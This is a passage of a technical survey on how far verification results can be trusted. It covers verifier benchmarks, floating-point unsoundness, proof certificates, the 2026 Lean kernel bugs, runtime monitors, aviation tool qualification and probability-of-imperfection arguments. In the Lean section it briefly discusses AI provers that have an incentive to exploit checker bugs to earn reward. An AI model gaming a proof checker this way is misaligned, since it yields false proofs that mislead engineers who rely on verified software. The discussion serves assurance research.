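In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) instead built networks whose structure guarantees their robustness. One design uses pairs of units that receive the same number s. The first unit outputs s + b, or 0 if that is negative, and the second does the same with s + c. Because b is larger than c, the first output is never smaller than the second. The network's score for the correct answer is a positive constant plus the average, across pairs, of the first output minus the second. Every other score is 0, so the correct answer always has the highest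 score.

This is easy for a person to see but hard for many verifiers to prove. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, b is 0.1 and c is −0.1. A verifier that considers the two units separately finds that the first output is at least 0 and the second is at most 0.9, so it can only conclude that the difference is at least −0.9. Because it does not account for both units receiving the same s, it has to split the problem into many smaller ones to recover the lost precision.

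Troxell and colleagues gave 225 such cases to five verifiers.

| Verifier | Correctly proved robust | Wrongly reported a counterexample | Ran out of time or undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The eight wrong answers are all false alarms, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances. For example, some tools gave wrong answers when the permitted change was 99.9% of the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

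They found a worse fault when they set the permitted change slightly above that size, so that a counterexample had to exist. To prove that a network always recognises a person, a verifier has to rule out every wrong answer, such as a bollard or a trolley. One popular verifier, which they do not name, checked each possibility but returned only the last result. If the network could mistake the person for a bollard but not for a trolley, and the trolley was checked last, the verifier reported that the network was robust. The fault occurred only with a particular optional step switched on, and the developers have since corrected it.

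Some labels in this benchmark are less certain than those from the construction with paired units. For 31 of the 225 cases, an optimisation program computed the smallest harmful change, and that program has numerical tolerances too. For another 22, Troxell and colleagues searched for a counterexample from 50 random starting points and kept the case if they found none, which is good evidence but not proof. Most of the labels rest on mathematics that a reader can check by hand. This is a big improvement on the competition, which takes a majority vote when numerical problems make the tools disagree. Such a vote would have counted auto_LiRPA's error twice if it included both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

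### The network that runs on the robot

A verifier can also prove a property of the network as a mathematical function that doesn't hold for the network running on the robot. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has too few digits to store 16,777,217, so subtracting 16,777,216 again gives 0. The same calculation gives 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the subtraction comes first.

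The output can change with the precision and the order of the additions, both of which depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images handled at once. On some hardware the order varies from run to run. The usual ways of computing bounds allow for rounding in the ideal network, but Szász and colleagues proved that these bounds are not guaranteed to cover every value that a deployed network can produce.

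They then built networks that behave well under one precision or order of addition and badly under another. One of these networks classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly at one precision and 0.1% at the other. They ran verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed the bad behaviour in at least two of the networks.

Szász and colleagues designed those networks to fail. In an ordinary network, rounding changes the answer only when two scores are almost equal, and an engineer can guard against that by requiring the verifier to prove that the top score leads the others by a small margin. The result matters more when the network comes from a supplier the engineer has no particular reason to trust. Szász and colleagues do not offer a finished remedy, but they expect that sound verification will have to assume a fixed environment and follow its exact precision, rounding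 and order of operations. For the delivery robot, that would mean choosing the onboard processor and software before the verification, and repeating the verification after any change to either.

### Certificates

One remedy for a faulty verifier is to make it produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. When a verifier finds that a property fails, it already gives a counterexample that anyone can replay on the model. Evidence that a property holds, called a *certificate*, is harder to devise.

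For the delivery robot on the dry floor, the certificate can be the list of 81 states that the model can reach. The checking program confirms three facts:

- Every starting state is on the list.
- Every transition from a state on the list leads to a state on the list.
- No state on the list has a gap of zero and a speed above zero.

If all three hold, no run can leave the list, so no run violates P. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the verifier found the list or how many bugs the verifier has. In the wet-floor example, the tool that drops fractions would produce a list on which the robot stops too early. A checking program with its own, correct arithmetic would find a transition that leads off the list. If the two programs shared the routine that calculates distances, the checking program would miss the error.

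A certificate for a probability can be shorter still. If one round of value iteration does not increase a claimed upper limit, the true value is no higher than that limit. One round raises the false 20% from the breakdown example to 20.00002%, so that claim fails. The upper limit from interval iteration, 40.00006%, passes.

SMT solvers and the simpler SAT solvers can write out a proof that a formula has no solution. These proofs can be enormous; one from 2016, about colouring whole numbers, took up some 200 terabytes. Zhou and colleagues mention a neural network verifier that produces checkable proofs, but its technique is specific to that tool and can't be used on most others.

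With certificates, engineers no longer need to trust the search, which is usually the largest and most heavily optimised part of a verifier. They still have to trust the program that checks the certificate and the step that translates the model and property into the checker's input format.

### Who verifies the verifier?

The program that checks certificates may have bugs. Someone can prove that it is correct, but then another program has to check that proof, and that program may have bugs too. Researchers usually end this regress by making the last program small and simple enough for people to read.

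The *trusted base* is everything that a proof doesn't check but that must be correct for the proof to establish its stated conclusion. For most model checkers and network verifiers, this includes the whole program. Theorem provers often have a smaller trusted base because they produce formal proofs, which are checked by a small part of the prover called the *kernel*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines formal proofs as proofs checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

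The idea goes back about half a century to Robin Milner, who designed a programming language for the purpose. Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) explains how it works. The language treats "theorem" as a protected type of data, and only the kernel's functions, one for each rule of logic, can create a theorem. The rest of the prover may be large and full of bugs, but it has to use those functions to create a theorem, so at worst it fails to find a proof.

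HOL Light, a prover of this kind, has a kernel of around 400 lines of code. KeYmaera, which Mitsch and colleagues used to prove their braking formula, had about 66,000 lines that users had to trust. Its successor, KeYmaera X, has about 1,700, but it still sends arithmetic questions to an outside solver, which users must also trust.

However short the kernel is, other sources of error remain. The people who read it can overlook a mistake. The compiler that translates it, the software and processor that run it, and the display that shows the result can all fail. The logic may also be inconsistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the chain of checks ends there in an assumption.

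Stopping at a small kernel is still reasonable. A false theorem gets through only if the kernel has a bug and the proof triggers it. That rarely happens when the proof's author is trying to follow the rules, but this reasoning is weaker when the author is searching for a flaw in them.

### What happened to Lean in 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but the theorem prover Lean and a separate checker called nanoda had both accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short "proof" of an obviously false statement, and Lean's developers had a correction ready an hour after his report.

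de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the error. De Moura is Lean's chief architect. Before it checks certain complicated data types, Lean's kernel replaces them with simpler ones. Any part that the simpler type did not use disappeared in the replacement, and the kernel never checked it. An ill-formed expression in that position was enough to prove anything. Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug, corrected a week earlier, and the disproof used an expression that the old version accepted. The fault was in the kernel's programming, and the logic it implements was sound.

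AI systems found other errors that summer. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin had found a kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before the Collatz episode. After that episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more using a model specialised in cybersecurity. Marc Ilunga, of the security company Trail of Bits, found a bug outside the kernel while using GPT-5.6 to review code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying its usual tick marks next to a nonsensical proof. The cause was a low-level function for cutting up text, but a user could not have told from the screen that the kernel's logic was not at fault.

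Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes this as a short spike after many years in which people found very few such bugs. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and he considers the reported cases publicity stunts. But an AI system that is rewarded for any proof that passes has an incentive to exploit bugs, because a hole in the kernel gets it the same reward as a real argument, and engineers are starting to use such systems to write proofs about software. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, advises running further tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

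### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic, in effect producing a certificate for every run, but the extra work made it too slow. He then turned to a checker that is proved correct once, for all runs. Claude wrote this checker, con-leche, and proved it correct under his supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it.

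The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts is true in a model built from sets. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. But the theorem assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked its proof, so trust in con-leche still depends on the program that caused the concern. This is less circular than it sounds, because the theorem could be false only if its proof had triggered an undiscovered bug in the official kernel, and nobody was trying to do that.

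The compiler and supporting software that con-leche relies on still have to be trusted. To reduce the risk from bugs in them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, so a compiler bug would probably not affect both in the same way.

Paulson also concludes from the Collatz episode that a prover's kernel should contain less. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types. In Isabelle, the prover that Paulson created, developers construct such types from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, so a mistake there cannot lead to a contradiction. He concedes that this is tedious and that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. The tedium seems worthwhile for a verifier that engineers will rely on for decades. Lean's developers have also begun to simplify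 their kernels.

### A second tool

Running a second verifier takes much less work than proving the first one correct, but its record is mixed. At the end of July, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a prover's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further bugs that Selsam found. Those bugs came from deliberate attempts to break the kernel, so Paulson may still be right about proofs written in good faith. They do show that a second checker can work. Even the Collatz disproof needed two separate bugs to succeed.

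Checking a result with a second tool works only if the two tools fail independently. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a library. Before counting two results as separate evidence, an engineer should ask which solver, library and algorithm each tool uses. The engineer should also ask who translated the model for the second tool, because if both tools use the same faulty translation, they will give the same wrong answer.

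The second method can be a calculation simple enough for a pocket calculator. For the delivery robot on the wet floor, vε + v²/2b gives 3.5 m, which shows that the tool's answer of 3 m is wrong.

### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation has a formal procedure for deciding how far to trust a tool. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a developer has to *qualify* a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets five levels of rigour. The strictest apply to tools that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. A verifier can only miss an existing error, so it usually needs the lowest level. It needs the next level up if the developer uses its results to justify skipping other checks and the software is in one of the two most critical classes.

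At the lowest level, the developer writes down what the tool must do in its intended use, then tests whether it does so. Nobody has to examine the tool's source code or the mathematics behind it. This method assumes that the tests resemble the real task closely enough. For example, if the tests used only whole-metre braking distances, a tool that drops fractions would pass them and be qualified.

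Qualification also covers only one version of a tool with particular settings. This restriction is sensible because α,β-CROWN gave different numbers of false answers depending on how it split the problem, and Marabou's false answers on one kind of network disappeared between 2023 and 2024. But the restriction makes qualification expensive for research tools that change every few months.

A model checker has to be qualified only if nobody checks its output, so it can avoid the requirement by producing certificates for another tool to check. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (2017), Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried both approaches with the model checker Kind 2. They prepared the documents to qualify Kind 2 itself, and also had it produce certificates for a separate proof checker, which would then be the only tool to qualify. The second approach takes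 more work at the start, but the proof checker does not have to be qualified again when developers change Kind 2's search methods.

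## Monitoring the assumptions while the system runs

A correct proof from a reliable verifier can stop applying when conditions change. The engineers may have measured the delivery robot's brakes on every floor, but the next morning a cleaner can mop the corridor, or somebody can leave a cabinet at a corner and shorten the robot's view. Some assumptions in the register therefore need checking for as long as the robot operates. A program that does this is a *runtime monitor*, and the general practice of checking a running system against formal conditions is *runtime verification*.

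### Turning an assumption into a check

To build a monitor, an engineer has to restate the assumption in terms of quantities the robot measures. The register requires the brakes to decelerate the robot at 2 m/s² or more. If the robot measures its speed every 0.1 s, and the brakes are fully on throughout the interval between two consecutive measurements, the speed should fall by at least 0.2 m/s or reach zero.

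Measurement errors complicate this check. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, the measured drop can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, which is half the expected drop of 0.2 m/s. If the monitor compares readings 0.5 s apart, the expected drop is 1 m/s and the same error hardly matters, but the warning comes later.

The sighting distance is harder to monitor, because the robot has only the first reading that shows a person, not the moment they came into view. In the model, people come into view at least 3 m away and the robot covers up to 1 m before its next reading, so the first reading should show a gap of at least 2 m. A shorter gap means that something is wrong, but a corner may have hidden the person, the sensor may have missed them once, or they may be walking towards the robot. A gap of 2 m or more is only weak evidence that the assumption holds, because about half of all encounters at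 a corner with only 2.5 m of view would still produce one.

A better check measures how much floor the sensor can see ahead and requires 3 m. It works without a person present, so it can fail before anyone is in danger. If the robot can see only 1.5 m past a corner, it can take the corner at 1.6 m/s, because it can stop within 1.44 m at that speed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some properties a model checker can verify cannot be monitored directly. For example, the liveness property "the parcel eventually arrives" can be monitored directly only if the engineers add a deadline.

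### Monitoring the assumption instead of the property

Monitoring only the safety property can miss a violated assumption or reveal it too late. *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (Aniculăesei, 2024) shows this with a model of a service robot much like the delivery robot. Aniculăesei verified that the robot is stationary whenever an obstacle in its lane is within one unit of distance, assuming that obstacles move at a speed of at most 2. She then let two obstacles move at up to 3 and left the robot unchanged. In one run, the robot happened to stop in time, and the property monitor reported nothing. In another, the monitor raised the alarm only when a fast obstacle had already reached the moving robot. A monitor that compares the obstacles' observed speeds with the assumed limit would have raised the alarm early in both runs.

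A monitor written separately from the environment model may express slightly different assumptions. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues avoid this in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018) by generating both the monitor and the model from one description, a *trace expression*, which defines the sequences of events that may occur.

Their example is a cruise-control program that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. The property is roughly that the car always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. When the researchers allowed every combination of the four facts, the model checker explored 949 states in about 20 minutes. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both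 pedals at once. These assumptions cut the search to 355 states and under five minutes.

Next they changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. The property is now false when every combination is allowed, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions stops the car from ever braking. It is still true under the two assumptions. The researchers ran the program in a simple motorway simulator, where accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor logged an error when the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions and identified the assumption the driver had broken.

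During testing, developers can use the log entry to see which assumption to revise before they run the model checker again. In service, logging a violated assumption doesn't prevent a crash, so Ferrando and colleagues want the violation to trigger a handover to a human or a failsafe system, or some reasoning about whether the car is still safe. They had not yet shown that the generated model faithfully represents the trace expression. If the model allowed less behaviour than the expression does, the monitor would accept behaviour that the model checker had never examined.

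### Deriving the check from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the verified model of a system's physical motion to derive the conditions that measurements must meet to be consistent with that model.

They illustrate it with a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. A controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds, anywhere from −1 litre per second (draining) up to (m − x)/ε. After each cycle, the monitor takes the old level x, the new level x⁺, the chosen flow f⁺ and the elapsed time t⁺, and checks that

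−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

The first condition means that the controller chose a permitted flow, the second that the water rose as the equation predicts, and the third that the controller ran on time. The last two conditions in the list rule out a negative amount of water. Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and its controller runs every 2 seconds. The controller may choose a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.5 and the level after 2 seconds is 9.6 litres instead of 10, the check fails. The tank hasn't overflowed, but the water didn't rise as the proof assumes, perhaps because the tank leaks.

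To derive these conditions, a theorem prover starts from the statement that the model has a run from the old measurements to the new ones, and simplifies it as far as the rules of logic allow. It can't finish the proof, because the new measurements don't exist yet. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, describes how the monitor completes the proof at runtime by putting in the measured values. This takes only simple arithmetic. It is easy to make a mistake when deriving the conditions by hand. For example, because the model resets its clock to zero in every cycle, someone could write t⁺ = 0, which would be wrong.

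Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes, the system is safe at each measurement. No real tank satisfies the equation for x⁺ exactly, so engineers add limited sensor error and disturbance to the model and prove it safe again. The monitor then checks whether some error within those limits explains the measurements.

The method produces three kinds of monitor.

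| Monitor | What it checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | Whether the last change in the measurements fits the model | A fail-safe action takes over; frequent failures mean that the model needs revising |
| Controller monitor | Whether the model permits the next command, before it reaches the motors | The monitor discards the command and substitutes one with a safety proof |
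| Prediction monitor | Whether a limited departure from the model could make the system unsafe before the next check | A fail-safe action takes over |

The prediction monitor is needed because the model monitor detects a departure only after it has happened, when the system may already be unsafe. The delivery robot's prediction monitor could allow for braking as weak as 1 m/s². With 3 m of view, the robot would just pass the monitor's check at 2 m/s. If the monitor had to allow for 0.8 m/s², the robot would fail the check and have to slow down, even on a dry floor. Somebody has to choose this limit because, as Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge, nobody can guarantee what happens between measurements without one.

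### Combining monitors that are unsure

Often a monitor can only estimate the probability that an assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, turn several such estimates into one confidence in the guarantee. They verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each, and calibrate it so that when it reports 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. If the guarantee needs two assumptions and their monitors report M₁ and M₂, the simplest combination is

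M = M₁ × M₂.

If the delivery robot is 90% confident in its brakes and 80% confident in its view, it is 72% confident that the proof applies.

The researchers tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were among those for which verification had succeeded. The other checked whether the last four observations fitted the equations for the vehicle's motion and sensors. In each of the 194 runs, there was a 33% chance that a fin would stick.

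The score in the results below is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. To measure overconfidence, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten bands and found the band where confidence most exceeded the actual rate of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Score | Average calibration error | Largest overconfidence |
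|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | 0.796 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Fit to the equations | 0.659 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product of the two | 0.821 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Square of the product | 0.821 | 0.239 | −0.044 |

The product scored only slightly better than the position monitor alone. Its reduction in overconfidence is more useful, but in the worst band a reported 90% could still mean a true 72%. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence but more than doubled the average error. A Bayesian combination scored 0.917, but it needs training data that records both monitors together, so teams can't develop the monitors separately. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest treating this kind of confidence as an early warning rather than the final test of safety, which seems right given these numbers.

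They also prove that the average error in predicting safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The term e₁ bounds the chance that the real system stays safe while doing something the model can't reproduce, e₂ bounds the chance that the model stays safe when the assumptions fail, and e₃ is the combined monitor's own calibration error. The first two terms represent false alarms. The monitor can't be more overconfident about safety than about the assumptions, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold.

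Multiplying the two figures presumes that the assumptions fail independently. Ruchkin and colleagues call this conservative unless the failures share a cause, but a shared cause seems to make the product more conservative. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and one puddle causes every failure of both, they hold together 90% of the time, while the product is 81%. A shared cause is dangerous for backup sensors, where only one has to work. If two sensors each work 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time, but if they always fail together, that drops to 90%.

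### Monitoring learned perception

Many monitors for neural networks flag inputs that look unlike the training data. Ruchkin and colleagues note that this approach is weak because nobody knows how much an unusual picture of a stop sign undermines a guarantee against collisions. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that monitors use explicit representations with a clear meaning instead of the network's internal activity.

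For the delivery robot, these could be statements such as "person at 2.4 m". If the reading half a second later is "corridor clear" and there is no door nearby, at least one reading is wrong, because nobody walking at an ordinary pace could have left the corridor in that time. The monitor can then keep the brakes on. This would catch a detection that flickers between readings, but not a person in a dark coat whom the network misses every time, because those readings would be consistent.

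The same limit applies to simpler sensors. If the robot measures its speed from its wheels and they lock on a wet floor, the measured speed drops to zero while the robot slides on, and the braking monitor wrongly records a quick stop. In *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), Mitsch and Platzer extend their method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. The engineers still have to know how large a sensor's error can be, and the error from a locked wheel exceeds any limit they would normally choose.

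### How early the robot must know that the floor is wet

With the earlier illustrative figure of 0.8 m/s² for braking on a wet floor, the robot satisfies P there at 1.8 m/s. It can slow from 2 m/s to 1.8 m/s in 19 cm on the dry floor, but it needs to start slowing more than 19 cm before the wet patch, because a person may come into view while the robot is still on the dry floor but has to do most of its braking on the wet one.

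The last safe moment comes when the robot is 1.33 m from the edge of the patch. If a person comes into view then, just after a reading:

1. The robot covers 1 m at full speed before it brakes.
2. It brakes over the remaining 0.33 m of dry floor, which brings it down to 1.63 m/s.
3. It needs another 1.67 m to stop on the wet floor.

That makes 3 m, exactly the distance available. The robot must therefore start slowing down at least 1.33 m before the edge. If it changes its speed only when it takes a reading, it may travel another metre before it acts on a warning. So the warning must come 2.33 m before the edge, or about 1.2 s ahead.

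The braking monitor can't provide this warning because it works only while the robot is braking. It collects no data in an empty corridor and starts only when the robot brakes for somebody already in the way, perhaps 2 m ahead. Half a second later the monitor has enough data to report weak brakes, but the robot then has 1.1 m left and needs 1.6 m to stop.

The robot could test its brakes every 10 m while nobody is in view. This still leaves a stretch of up to nearly 12 m in which the proof doesn't hold, since the test covers only the floor under the wheels. A camera that recognises wet floors from far enough away would do better, though it would bring back the problems of learned perception. The simplest solution is for the cleaner to switch the robot to a slower mode before mopping. Or the engineers could limit it to 1.8 m/s all the time, which reduces its speed by a tenth and makes the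 warning unnecessary for this floor. A monitor is more valuable where a cautious assumption would restrict the robot much more than that, or for floors worse than anyone allowed for.

### After the warning

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with weak brakes. A monitor can detect that the vehicle no longer slows down as fast as it should, but it can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Choosing the fallback and verifying it are separate tasks, and both are difficult.

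The common Simplex arrangement keeps a simple, trusted controller ready to take over from a complex one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors work in a similar way, but they also check that the physical behaviour fits the model. If the fallback is to brake and the brakes no longer fit the model, the proof that braking is safe no longer applies. The fallback therefore needs a proof with weaker assumptions than the proof for normal behaviour. At 1 m/s, for example, the delivery robot can stop within 3 m even if its brakes manage only 0.2 m/s², so slowing to a crawl is a reasonable fallback, provided that the robot slows down before it meets anyone. An aircraft can't use this fallback because it can't stop or slow to a crawl in flight.

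The monitor also needs checking, because a broken monitor raises no alarm, just like a working one whose assumption holds. Aniculăesei requires engineers to test each monitor by breaking its assumption on purpose. Mitsch and Platzer guard against rounding errors by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Their monitor passes a measurement only if the whole range passes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof to the executable program, which they tried on ordinary robot hardware. They used three theorem provers and verified one of them in another to keep the trusted base small, but they could not eliminate it, because each verifier would need another to check it.

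### Systems that change after approval

Tyres wear, sensors drift, and engineers install new software. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that a machine should carry a model of its own components and another of the limits within which a regulator approved it. They call this *self-certification*, though the machine only checks whether it is still within its approved limits and doesn't approve itself for new ones. If a sensor that should deliver 20 updates a second delivers only 10, the machine can alert its operator, change its mission, ignore that sensor or rely on others. Updates that arrive on time but contain wrong data are harder to detect.

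Leahy and colleagues consider a more ambitious step, a system that re-verifies itself by running new simulations or tests when something changes. They raise the objection that someone then has to verify the component that does this. That component would also decide whether to keep the machine in service, probably with no engineer watching.

The objection is less serious when only a number has changed. The stopping-distance formula that Mitsch and colleagues proved holds for any braking rate, so a robot that measures weaker brakes can use the new figure to calculate a new speed limit. The engineers have to trust the measurement and a few lines of arithmetic. Running a model checker again is much less dependable. When Aniculăesei raised the obstacles' top speed from 2 to 3 in her model, the checker ran out of memory, and a robot's onboard computer is unlikely to do better. If the change is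 a retrained perception network, there may be no formula to update, and the engineers have to go back through the register before the robot returns to the corridor.

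## Deciding how much weight a verification result can carry

Before the delivery robot goes back into the corridor, someone has to accept the engineers' case for it, with or without restrictions, or reject it. Suppose the building's manager will tolerate one collision in 100,000 encounters with people. The engineers have proved that there will be no collisions if every assumption in the register is true, but the proof doesn't provide a collision rate to compare with the manager's limit.

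*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes the same problem for aircraft. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If ten subsystems each have ten ways to fail catastrophically, each of those hundred failures can happen at most about once in a billion hours, which is where aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from. Realistic random testing can measure rates down to about one failure in 10,000 uses, and Rushby cites a calculation that testing to the aircraft figure could take 114,000 years. Developers therefore try to show that critical software is correct, which is a different kind of claim from a failure rate.

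### The probability of imperfection

Rushby develops a way to connect the two that was proposed by Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability. An assessor estimates the probability that the software is *perfect*, meaning that it will never cause a critical failure however long it runs. Perfection requires more than correctness, because software that meets a wrong requirement is correct but imperfect.

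The delivery robot is imperfect if anything the proof depends on is wrong in a way that could cause a collision. Let p be the probability that it is imperfect, and q the probability that an imperfect robot hits the person in a randomly chosen encounter. Then

P(collision) = P(collision | perfect) × (1 − p) + P(collision | imperfect) × p = 0 × (1 − p) + q × p = pq.

The term for a perfect robot is zero because such a robot never hits anyone. Since q can't exceed 1, the probability of a collision can't exceed p.

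The robot in the corridor is either perfect or not, so p measures the assessor's doubt that it is perfect. Rushby also interprets p as a frequency, the share of imperfect systems among all those that comparable teams might have built and verified for the same job.

### What a 1% doubt allows, and what testing adds

Suppose the assessor estimates a 1% chance that some assumption is false and knows nothing about the consequences. Then q, the chance of a collision per encounter if an assumption is false, could be as high as 1, and the proof supports only an upper bound of one collision in 100 encounters, a thousand times the manager's limit. If there is good evidence that even an imperfect robot would hit someone in no more than one encounter in 1,000, the bound falls to 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which just meets the limit.

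That average combines a 99% chance that the robot never hits anyone with a 1% chance that it hits one person in every 1,000. Robots of the same design either all have the flaw or all lack it, so buying ten doesn't spread the risk.

Over long periods, the proof is worth more than this rate suggests. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability of surviving n independent uses without failure as

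(1 − p) + p(1 − q)ⁿ.

This never falls below 1 − p, however large n becomes, so the robot has at least a 99% chance of never hitting anyone. If the engineers relied on a failure rate alone, they would have to demonstrate a rate of about one collision in a million encounters to get the same 99% for just 10,000 encounters.

Testing reduces the uncertainty about q. If an imperfect robot hit people often, a trial would soon expose it, and if it almost never did, the flaw would matter little. The most dangerous value of q therefore lies in between. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that an assessor can use this worst value and doesn't need to estimate how likely each q is. After r encounters without a collision, the probability of getting through n more is at least

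((1 − p) + p(1 − q)ʳ⁺ⁿ) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − q)ʳ),

with q chosen to make the result as small as possible. For p = 1% and 1,000 collision-free trials, this gives:

| Further encounters | Highest chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% (about 1 in 270,000) |
| 100 | 0.035% |
| 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.72% |
| Any number | 1% |

Without the trials, every row would be 1%. With them, the figure for the next encounter is well within the manager's limit, but the trials give less reassurance the further the prediction extends beyond the evidence. A sensible manager would approve 1,000 encounters and then review. Rushby and colleagues argue that aircraft certification already works this way in effect, because six months of flying without failure by a small fleet justifies six more months with a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical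 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of the method for self-driving vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping".

The worst-case calculation keeps an assessor who knows nothing about q from underestimating the risk by treating all its values as equally likely. That assumption seems cautious because it implies that an imperfect robot hits, on average, half the people it meets. But almost any such robot would then have a collision within 1,000 trials, so 1,000 clean trials would reduce the calculated chance of a collision in the next encounter to one in 100 million, about 370 times lower than the worst-case figure.

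These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that failure-free trials may not raise confidence at all, unless the assessor has other evidence against the pessimistic explanations for them. Trials in one setting also count for less in another. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting that is less hazardous than its old one. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence only from 84% to 90%.

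A single collision caused by the design raises p to 100%. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because it matches what happens when a supposedly faultless product fails. People withdraw it, find the fault, and start a new argument for the repaired version.

### The objection that the 1% is a judgement

Nobody measured the 1%. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well only when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, concede that nobody had experience assessing probabilities of imperfection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute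 number on confidence in a safety argument, though it expects comparisons to be useful.

Anyone who approves the robot because of a proof has already judged the doubt to be small enough. Writing that doubt down as a number lets others challenge it, and with the worst-case method, it is the only number anyone has to guess.

An assessor can also divide the total doubt among its sources. Rushby considers errors in writing the formal model and property the largest concern, followed by gaps in what the analysis covered, with unsound tools a distant third. For a total doubt of about one in 10,000, he would allow one in 100,000 for the tools. He leaves out wrong requirements because he is considering small backup systems whose requirements come directly from the safety analysis of the whole system. Leaving them out for a robot that has to recognise people would give the verification result too much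 weight.

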